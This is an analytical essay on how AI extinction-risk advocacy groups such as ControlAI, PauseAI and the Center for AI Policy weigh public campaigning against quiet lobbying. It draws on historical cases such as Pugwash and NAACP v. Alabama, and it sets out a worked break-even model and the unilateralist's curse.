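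### Support for AI risk groups since September 2026

The best opportunity so far to see how official attacks affect AI risk groups came in September 2026, with President Trump's posts and the Justice Department's notice on foreign agents. PauseAI UK's sign-ups rose sharply that month, but a London newspaper was already reporting the surge the day after Trump's posts and attributed it to fear of extinction. Because the group is British, its figures are also weak evidence of whether Americans were afraid to join such a group.

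Later figures are no easier to interpret. Turnout at PauseAI UK's London march in November was roughly in line with the group's earlier growth. The extinction warnings may have raised it while the hostility from Washington lowered it, or neither may have made much difference. The donations MIRI has announced and Gallup's poll on data centres both came before September, and the poll didn't measure support for any organisation.

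None of these figures isolates the effect of official attacks on support for AI risk groups, so any claim that Trump's hostility has silenced these groups or helped them recruit is a guess.

The groups could learn more from their own records. If PauseAI US keeps a dated list of sign-ups, cancelled memberships and donations, it could compare the days before and after each attack. June would be a better month to study than September, because Republicans in Congress sent their first letters about Chinese influence that month, when extinction warnings were not dominating the news. Those letters were mainly about data centres, so any effect on PauseAI might be small. The list would also miss people who considered joining but decided against it. To learn about them, the group would have to survey people who read its website or attended one event and never came back.

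Trump's posts gave the public little reason to be outraged on the groups' behalf. As Basu reported, he attacked the leaders of AI companies, who are unlikely to attract sympathy. He alleged a conspiracy, but no volunteer had lost a job or gone to jail because of the posts. They may matter more if the government later acts against a particular group, because some of his supporters will already believe the group deserves it.

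## How quiet influence works and where it fails

A group that stays out of the news will have few defenders if officials act against it, but it may win the trust of the handful of people who write a law or decide how to apply it.

### What a private meeting can do

Legislators and their staff deal with many more subjects than they can study. The head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress from 2023 to 2025, estimated that the average congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An aide with so little time will often welcome a reliable summary from someone who knows the subject.

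Privacy also lets politicians admit what they don't know. A basic question about extinction asked on television might be replayed at the next election, whereas an MP in a private meeting can even stop calling the idea science fiction without explaining why. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meeting British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, often support ControlAI's campaign by the end of a meeting.

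Quiet influence may leave no public trace. In three cases, congressional offices accepted changes that CAIP proposed to their draft bills, such as wider powers for a safety office. The legislator gets the credit, which makes the advice easier to accept. But voters don't know that the group helped shape the bill, and another lobbyist can get the changes removed just as quietly.

### Why low attention usually favours business

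The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied this kind of lobbying in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares disputes over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because most voters didn't care about the subject. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains that managers rely on strong lobbying and on legislators and reporters being willing to defer to their expertise. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

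This is awkward for a small group with a low profile, because it means competing with companies where they are strongest. British records of ministers' meetings show how unequal that competition can be. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the science and technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all the organisations from outside the industry. Someone writing as lgonza produced the analysis with another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI was mainly trying to reach backbenchers, so it wasn't competing for most of those meetings, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. But the imbalance is roughly what Culpepper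 would expect.

An American case from 2025 also fits his theory. That June, technology companies pushed for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in President Trump's large spending bill. Eight of the biggest companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Issue One, a political reform group. State officials and civil society groups then drew attention to the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. But the industry didn't give up when the subject became noisy, and by the end of August its allies had launched Leading the Future, a network set up to spend money on elections.

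Research on lobbying in the European Union suggests that a group's choice should depend on what it is asking for. *David and Goliath in Brussels* (De Bruycker, 2016) reports that groups with popular positions do much better when they use the media, while groups with unpopular positions generally do better lobbying behind the scenes. *Lobbying strategies and success* finds that whether inside or outside lobbying works better depends on the issue and on the other tactics a group uses. Business did worse than citizen groups across 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, but it could still protect its interests when few groups opposed it or when the elected parliament had little say.

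An AI risk group may therefore need a different approach for each demand. Regulation is popular. In a British survey that Transformer cites, 72% of people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, so a group that wants safety tests has good reason to ask for them publicly. The case for halting superintelligence because it might kill everyone does badly in short messages, but an hour with a legislator gives a group time to answer objections.

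### What insiders won on AI and how long it lasted

Transformer credits the insiders with three main gains in government. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. That autumn Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute and hired researchers from leading laboratories, and other countries copied it. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, included transparency rules and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. AI safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had championed both measures.

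Quiet work only partly explains these decisions. Officials made them after the open letters and extinction warnings of early 2023, which had made it much easier for an adviser to raise AI risk without sounding eccentric.

Trump cancelled the executive order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Presidents can cancel orders as easily as they issue them, and few voters would have missed this one. The AI Act is harder to repeal because it is legislation, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of its main requirements. The British institute survived a change of governing party in 2024, perhaps because it asked less of the companies, which mostly give it access to their models voluntarily.

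These public bodies also have small budgets. LawAI (2026) notes reports that Meta offered a single AI researcher a package worth €190 million. The British institute, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office each had a smaller annual budget than that, and the American body's was about $10 million.

Influence inside companies can be just as fragile. Transformer reports that safety researchers have persuaded laboratories to set aside computing power for their work, though critics suspect that the companies use this to look responsible while carrying on as before. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team, but it disbanded the team the following May.

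### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI has the best-documented inside campaign of any AI risk group. It began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts and about three staff on the work. It asks each of them to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security. Signatories also call on Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP can sign fairly comfortably because Labour made that promise.

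By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatures and had held more than 160 meetings, lgonza reports. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Even if every meeting was with a different politician who was not already a supporter, that rate accounts for only about 80 signatures, so roughly 45 people must have signed without a briefing or supported the cause beforehand. Politicians who accept an invitation are also probably more open to the argument than those who ignore it. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons had therefore signed.

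The total was already above 110 in January 2026, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave it as "more than 125" in July. Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI may have reached most of the easily persuaded, or it may have put its effort elsewhere. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, it claims to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany.

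In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). The minister rejected the idea, arguing that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). ControlAI had advised on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, proposed by a group of MPs in March, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

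ControlAI then drafted a bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, the same week that warnings from AI company staff dominated the news. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI could use the attention because it already had a bill and an MP willing to introduce it.

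After two years, ControlAI had won plenty of attention in Parliament but no law. The government refused to support the bill, and backbenchers' bills very rarely become law. Burnham did promise to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain, though a lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

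lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited politicians unusually quickly for its size. Another comparison is less flattering. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005 onwards, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The motion asked less of them than ControlAI's statement does, but Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The Big Ask had a far larger staff and a cause that most people had heard of, so its success doesn't show that ControlAI should have started with letters.

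ControlAI also seeks publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. It paid for a video with another creator that got 1.6 million views, and sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million. ControlAI says on its website that politicians support the campaign partly because of thousands of messages from the public, but lgonza estimates that emails alone produced only five to ten signatures. ControlAI seems to have recruited most of these politicians through its briefings. This shows that an inside strategy can gain supporters, but not that avoiding publicity would help.

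An inside group also has to work through allies who have their own aims. Luciana Berger, the former MP who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. A minister could agree to the investment but put off the guardrails.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

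CAIP did much of what an inside group is supposed to do. Its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and more than 150 aides came to its briefings. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills and drafted a law that would have required licences for the most powerful models, with independent auditors to test them. It ran out of money in 2025 and closed.

A former employee wrote afterwards that nobody really knew how much difference CAIP had made. This was partly because the group was young, but also because much of an inside group's work has to stay private, and a donor can't easily check whether a conversation with an aide changed anything. ControlAI can at least show its donors a list of signatures, and MIRI could point to a bestselling book.

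CAIP also made mistakes. It hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lost two founding staff members after disagreements about its direction. But money for advocacy groups was scarce anyway. The same employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. American donors can't deduct gifts to the kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely, and many foundations can't fund one at all.

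CAIP had no large membership, so it had few people to ask for small donations when the big donors turned it down. Its closure also wasted some of its earlier work. Aides who had come to trust its staff lost their contact, and the former employee knew of no other organisation developing such ambitious draft laws.

### The Pugwash conferences

Scientists who feared nuclear war built a private network that lasted much longer. In July 1957, 22 of them from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. They came as individuals and talked in private, so a physicist could try out a compromise without committing a government to it. The Pugwash meetings have continued ever since, and in 1995 the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

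Some participants could report what they heard directly to national leaders. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before he became President Kennedy's science adviser. The Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to travel, which limited what they could say but meant officials in Moscow would hear about the discussion.

People often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy. But the two governments couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty left underground tests legal and didn't need the boxes. Pugwash helped the negotiators understand the problem, but the Cuban missile crisis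 and public alarm about radioactive fallout gave their leaders stronger reasons to sign a treaty.

Pugwash has a better claim to some credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. From 1964, American scientists argued at its meetings that such defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues at first found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon, but several were later persuaded. By 1967 American officials were making the same argument directly, and the defences were also expensive and unreliable, so nobody can say how much the scientists' talks contributed to the treaty.

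Even a network as distinguished as Pugwash had trouble with its patron and with politicians. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the first meeting, was an outspoken friend of the Soviet Union and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and the organisers looked for other donors. Pugwash's meetings with Soviet scientists were private, but in 1961 the Senate subcommittee that had investigated SANE and Linus Pauling published a critical staff analysis of the conferences.

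The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, follow a similar model. Western and Chinese scientists meet privately and then publish a joint statement, as they did in Beijing in March 2024. Most AI risk groups couldn't arrange such talks, because they depend on scientists whose own governments listen to them. A small group can still supply research or help pay for a meeting, though if it is American, a politician like Tom Cotton would probably ask about its involvement.

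### A public organisation with private members

A group can speak publicly while keeping its members' names private. In the 1950s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was among the best-known organisations in the United States, but its members in Alabama could lose their jobs or face violence if their neighbours learned they belonged.

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general went to court to stop the NAACP from operating in the state, arguing that it had not registered as an out-of-state corporation. A judge ordered it to hand over its records. The NAACP eventually produced nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members, and the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. The justices accepted evidence that members had suffered reprisals when their names came out in the past.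 They reasoned that forced disclosure would probably drive people out of the association, and that the state's wish to check a registration matter didn't justify this harm.

The protection has limits. The ruling didn't shield the names of the NAACP's officers and employees, which the group was willing to disclose. The court also left standing a 1928 decision that let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership lists, citing the Klan's record of violence and intimidation. Later rulings allow the government to publish the names of campaign donors unless a group can show a reasonable probability of harassment. Charities got more protection in 2021, when the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made them all report their largest donors to the state.

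Winning in court can also take too long to save an organisation's work. Alabama's courts found other reasons to keep the NAACP out, and it couldn't operate there again until 1964, eight years after the case began. A group with PauseAI UK's budget could hardly pay lawyers for that long. The ruling also has no force in Britain, where the law treats political opinions as sensitive data but makes exceptions for the police.

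The law can't protect names that a group has already made public. PauseAI's Discord server was public, so reporters didn't need a court order to look for messages from the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. If a group collects little information about its supporters and restricts who can see it, a leak will expose less. The group can do this and still give interviews every day. But once someone demands records or an investigation seems likely, it must preserve all the records it has.

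### Quiet advocacy in China

Where a government punishes independent organising, publicity can endanger everyone involved. For her book *Mobilizing Without the Masses* (2017), the political scientist Diana Fu studied groups that helped migrant workers in China. Many of these groups were not officially registered as nonprofits. They taught workers about labour law and coached them to press their own claims for unpaid wages or injuries, alone or in very small numbers. Fu calls this "disguised collective action". Officials then faced one worker or a few instead of an organised crowd, and the Chinese censorship studies also suggest that the authorities fear organised crowds most.

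Some workers got compensation this way. But the groups could not build a large membership that might defend them, and their safety depended on officials' tolerance. In December 2015 police in Guangdong province detained several labour activists, and courts later convicted some of them. A law that took effect in 2017 put foreign nonprofits under police supervision, which made it harder to get money from abroad.

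Chinese organisations that work on AI safety operate quite differently from the labour groups. They want officials and scientists to know about them, but they don't recruit the public or hold protests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes research, holds public forums and advises companies. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In February 2025, leading universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes.

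The experts have some room to work because the Chinese government agrees with part of their argument. An official framework published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks. Outsiders can't tell whether the experts persuaded officials or whether officials were already worried and allowed them to speak. The experts could do little in public if the government decided to race ahead regardless.

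A foreign group can harm Chinese colleagues by publicising its contact with them. A photograph of a Beijing researcher with PauseAI's banner might help with fundraising in London but make the researcher look like part of a foreign protest movement. The researcher should decide how visible the contact is.

### When outsiders describe a quiet group first

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of technology advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation supported by Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Such fellowships are legal and common in Washington, and Horizon said it didn't tell its fellows what to think. But many readers first learned of Horizon from this story about a billionaire's network.

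David Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" two years later was broader. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by wealthy donors. He exaggerated, since people have many reasons of their own to distrust AI. But wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They had spent much less explaining themselves to everyone else, and Sacks could describe their work to an audience that had heard no other account of it.

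Publicity doesn't stop such attacks. The industry's political committees call well-known campaigners doomers too, and accuse them of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic.

Some people who share the groups' fears also object to quiet work on democratic grounds. In a discussion of ControlAI's proposal *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader argued that influencing governments without involving the public risks leaving only officials with the power to change course. ControlAI replied that it planned to inform both governments and the public. Legislators also have a practical reason to want the public involved. If no constituents have asked for an AI bill, its sponsor cannot cite public demand when opponents call it a favour to lobbyists.

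A group can reduce the suspicion by publishing its funders, its aims and the bills it has drafted. It can still meet people privately and keep what they say confidential. ControlAI had openly invited MPs to introduce its bill, so when Sobel introduced it, reporters had no secret to expose.

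## Weighing exposure against a low profile: a worked model

A five-person group approached by a broadcaster must weigh a fairly likely gain, such as some new members, against a small chance of something much worse. Nobody can measure either one well, but a simple formula still helps because it shows which guesses matter most and what people disagree about.

### The break-even point

The formula needs five quantities:

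- B is the net benefit of exposure before any hostile response. It includes members, money and standing, minus any harm that the coverage does on its own.
- r is the probability of a hostile response that exposure adds, compared with staying quiet. If a quiet group has a 5% chance of facing an investigation and a public one has a 15% chance, r is 10%.
- b is the chance that the response backfires.
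- L is the loss if the response succeeds.
- G is the gain if the response backfires.

A hostile response costs L with probability 1 − b and brings in G with probability b, so its average cost is (1 − b)L − bG. Exposure pays, on average, when

B > r[(1 − b)L − bG]

All numbers below are illustrative. Let B be 10, L 100 and G 40, in any unit. The loss is then ten times the benefit, roughly what a group would lose if the response shut it down when it could have gained the same benefit ten more times. If b is 0.3, the average loss from a response is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58. Exposure breaks even when r is 10/58, or about 17%.

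| Assumptions (B = 10, G = 40) | Average cost of a hostile response | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|
| L = 100, b = 0.1 | 86 | 12% |
| L = 100, b = 0.3 | 58 | 17% |
| L = 100, b = 0.6 | 16 | 63% |
| L = 150, b = 0.3 | 93 | 11% |

In the last row, each of five other groups also loses 10 if a response succeeds, perhaps because a new law applies to all of them or a shared donor is scared off. A group that ignores those losses will accept an added risk of up to 17%, but the groups together lose if the added risk is above 11%.

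The result depends heavily on b, the chance of a backfire. If b were above about 71%, the group would benefit on average from being attacked. An estimate that high may well be too optimistic, because people more readily remember the crackdowns that backfired, and administrative pressure seldom causes outrage.

For an ordinary interview, r may be quite small. OpenAI sent its subpoenas to groups that were influencing decisions it cared about, and American politicians have asked mostly about foreign money. A group that already lobbies may therefore add little risk by appearing on television. If r is 3% and b is 0.1, the average loss from the added risk is 2.6, compared with a benefit of 10.

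Exposure can also help a group that would have faced a hostile response anyway. Suppose a quiet group has a 10% chance of facing a hostile response, and becoming known to reporters and legislators raises b from 0.1 to 0.3. The average loss from a response then falls from 86 to 58. A 10% chance of avoiding 28 of loss is worth 2.8, which raises the break-even r from 17% to about 22%. But exposure helps in this way only if the people who learn about the group come to trust it.

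### What the averages leave out

A group that closes can't make up the loss next year. If r is 10% and b is 0.3, exposure passes the test comfortably, but it adds a 7% chance of a successful hostile response each year. If a successful response always closes the group, exposure adds about a 30% chance of closure over five years. A donor who supports ten such groups can average this risk across them, because most will survive, but the five people who work at one of the groups can't.

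A director might also accept a risk for the organisation when the harm would fall mainly on someone else, such as a volunteer with an insecure visa or a colleague in China. The group should ask those people first, because an overall gain doesn't make the risk fair to them.

A quiet group can go public later, but exposure is hard to undo, so waiting is valuable if the group expects to learn more about r. Suppose it thinks r is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, and that it will find out which by watching what happens to other groups for six months. With an average r of 15%, going public now is worth 10 − 0.15 × 58 = 1.3. If the group waits, it can go public only if r turns out to be 5%, when exposure is worth 7.1. The chance of that is 50%, so waiting is worth about 3.6.

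Waiting also has a downside if AI advances quickly. If the benefit of exposure fell from 10 to 5 during those six months, waiting would be worth only just over 1, and the group should go ahead now. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the time left to slow AI is probably short, and that more money would be useful within weeks, not months. Someone who expects decades of gradual progress can use the same formula with the same r and reasonably decide to wait.

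Finally, r and b vary with the country and the tactic, so a group can't use the same estimates for an interview and a blockade. A peaceful march in London adds little to what the police already know, whereas announcing one in China could end the organisation. Blocking a company's doors raises r, and may lower b because fewer people will think an arrest unjust.

### The unilateralist's curse

Any AI risk group can go public without asking the others, but the result affects them all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much action even when everyone means well. Suppose several groups honestly estimate the value of a step that would do somewhat more harm than good, and some overestimate it. If one group is optimistic enough, it will take the step, however many others decide against it. This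 resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and p at 10%, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg derive p from a model in which each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent deciding alone will wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half. The agents can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Under one set of assumptions, a single agent could act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1.

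Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the curse. The agents can share what they know. Each can also suppose that they are the most optimistic member of the group and lower their estimate accordingly. Or they can follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still disagree with it. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

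For AI risk groups, 65% is probably too high. The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently, but they read the same forums and share donors, so they will often be wrong together. If they always made the same mistake, the chance would fall to 10%. The curse also concerns harm to the common good, so a group that risks only its own future doesn't need a vote. In the table, the curse applies to the 50 points that five other groups lose.

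This argument is also weaker once somebody has already taken the step. AI companies' own staff and chief executives warned the world in September 2026, so one more interview after that could hardly make extinction risk public. A group could still do irreversible harm on its own in narrower ways, for example by publishing a private joint plan or staging a stunt that the press attributes to everyone.

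### How the same argument can entrench silence

The same arithmetic applies when any one group can block a campaign. If ten groups agree to speak only when all consent, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that a good campaign never starts. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and mention the veto that five countries hold in the United Nations Security Council.

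They also concede that much progress has come from people who defied their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against releasing them. If people are already too reluctant to act alone, a principle of conformity makes that problem worse.

Several writers think people are reluctant enough, or too reluctant. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists pressures that already hold people back, including loyalty to friends and fear of losing funding or promotion. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires. If so, a conscious effort to conform would go too far.

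Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, sees such a bias in AI safety. Junior researchers hesitate to criticise the leading laboratories, where many hope to work. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. If Douglas is right, a vote among AI safety organisations would partly reflect the preferences of their donors and future employers. The theory assumes that everyone votes for what they think serves the common good, so a majority for silence would deserve less deference.

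Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often catch one person's mistake. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of testing exist to find dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. This warning applies mainly to people who build AI. A clumsy interview is much less dangerous than an untested drug, although campaigners face fewer checks than drug developers.

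A commenter on the "Mostly Good" post proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise. A small group could apply this by consulting the organisations that would share the damage, taking their objections seriously, and setting a deadline for its decision so that one nervous ally can't delay the campaign forever.

### Whether campaigning for a pause does net harm

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously think campaigns for a pause do more harm than good. Much of their argument with the campaigners has taken place on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the argument concerns B, so the two sides could agree about the risk of a hostile response and still disagree about going public.

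The most basic disagreement is whether a pause would be good at all. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. On that view, B is negative because the campaign might succeed, and caution about publicity would not help. By contrast, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from regulating AI too much tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and sees little danger in involving the public.

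Others fear that warnings about a powerful technology make people want it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that early AI safety researchers avoided attention partly to avoid setting off a race. Bostrom's book on the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014), helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. This harm lowers B, but only by the amount that further publicity would add. That amount must be much smaller than it was in 2014, because companies and governments have known for years that AI may be powerful, though publicity could still lead them to put more money and urgency into it.

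Anton Leicht makes the fullest case that a popular movement would hurt other groups in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that a few thousand organised supporters matter to a politician mainly as a sign of a wider public mood. If it comes out that donors paid to recruit them, the politician may start to dismiss people who were worried all along. A movement also needs a stable demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. For example, Leicht says a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would be unworkable now.

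The damage Leicht describes would occur even if no authority responded, so it reduces B. If a group gains 10 from exposure but five others lose 2 each, the net benefit to all of them is zero, and even a small added risk makes exposure a mistake. A critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* makes a cruder version of this complaint, saying that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" make other advocates look less serious. Someone replied by asking for evidence. The experiments on radical flanks suggest that moderates can gain from such a contrast, provided people can tell the groups apart.

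In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht doubts that AI has the right moderates to benefit from a radical proposal. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres in spring 2026, moderate Democrats attacked it within hours instead of proposing a milder version. Leicht also fears that a coalition with many grievances would pass an American ban and leave the difficult international treaty for later. Money, chips and researchers would then move to countries where American voters had no influence.

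*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that an anti-AI movement is growing regardless of what Leicht wants, so people worried about extinction should join and steer it. Leicht agreed in the comments that the movement would happen anyway. But he doubted that this group could steer it precisely enough, and thought they were more likely to damage their own position by attaching it to the movement.

That exchange narrows the dispute to how much a small group can steer the movement and how much the group's reputation suffers. Harm that the movement would do anyway doesn't count, because B compares outcomes with and without the group seeking exposure. Irreplaceable's walkout in October offers some evidence for both sides. Only three of its 18 listed partners appear to work mainly on AI, alongside much larger bodies such as National Nurses United and Public Citizen. But the walkout's web page quotes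 a warning that AI "could kill all humans", so the extinction message had reached a coalition that mostly formed around other causes.

Campaigners accused of doing net harm often reply that their work is neglected. Gates calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates used to work in it full-time, and the post is mostly summaries that the organisations wrote about themselves. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, say that substantial money and effort now go to slowing AI. Both claims could be true, since efforts to slow AI include lobbying and policy research as well as protest. Neglect makes B larger for each pound spent, because the first few organisers in a city achieve more than the fiftieth, but it can't make a harmful campaign useful.

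Two other disputes concern what a group demands and whom it works with, more than how visible it is. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises the idea that safety-minded companies must stop on their own and raise awareness, whatever their competitors do. Alexander wants a global pause and thinks mass awareness helps to achieve one. If a pause is impossible, Alexander's fallback is for cautious companies to be ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. A protest that pushes only the most cautious company to stop could weaken that fallback.

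The other dispute is about party politics. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that partisan support does little harm to a cause that is already popular. One of its examples is President Trump, who it says retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular. If the argument is right, groups that fear polarisation subtract too much from B. A few examples from two presidencies can't settle the question, and a group that needs votes from both parties has more to lose if the argument is wrong.

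### Lawful middle courses

A group that wants some of the benefit of exposure with less of the risk has several lawful options. An option can pass the break-even test and still be worse than another. Suppose a television interview has a B of 10 and an r of 12%, while an interview with a specialist magazine has a B of 6 and an r of 2%. If the average harm from a hostile response is 58, television has a net value of about 3 and the magazine almost 5.

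One option is to let experts speak at events where the audience can question them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from an evening event at Harvard University about MIRI's book. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unchecked AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

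The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the general public. The second survey was taken right after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Still, an evening like this allows time for objections and attracts few hostile strangers. A professor who speaks under their own name has an employer and a reputation that a new campaign group lacks.

Local speakers may persuade neighbours who would find an expert boring, but a group has less control over what they say. John Sherman, who now runs his own campaign to warn the public, told Transformer that the movement needs "regular people, going into their own communities". The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains online video makers for similar work.

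The choice of outlet can matter more than the amount of publicity. ControlAI reached far more people by paying for videos with other YouTube creators than through its own channel. Viewers already liked these presenters, so ControlAI didn't have to make its own staff famous. But it did have to fit in with YouTube's style, and a title like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which The Philadelphia Inquirer gives as an example, could embarrass a group at its next meeting with a minister.

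When a group publishes its accounts, people are less likely to suspect that someone else controls it. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch how AI safety money reaches advocacy groups, and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the main funders. Publishing how much each funder gives, and how much say it has in decisions, probably lowers r. It may also raise b, because an accusation of secret control is less convincing against a group with public accounts. Disclosure won't satisfy officials who object to the donors themselves. Some donors may also stop giving if they fear harassment, so a group should agree with donors on what it will publish before taking their money.

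Legal preparation mainly reduces L. Before seeking publicity, a group can find a lawyer, arrange insurance, save for legal fees, and decide how to preserve its records and who will handle a demand for them. If this costs 2 and cuts L from 100 to 60, the net benefit of exposure falls to 8, but the average cost of a hostile response falls from 58 to 30, so the break-even r rises from 17% to about 27%. None of this obstructs a lawful investigation, and orderly records help a group comply with a valid demand sooner and at lower cost.

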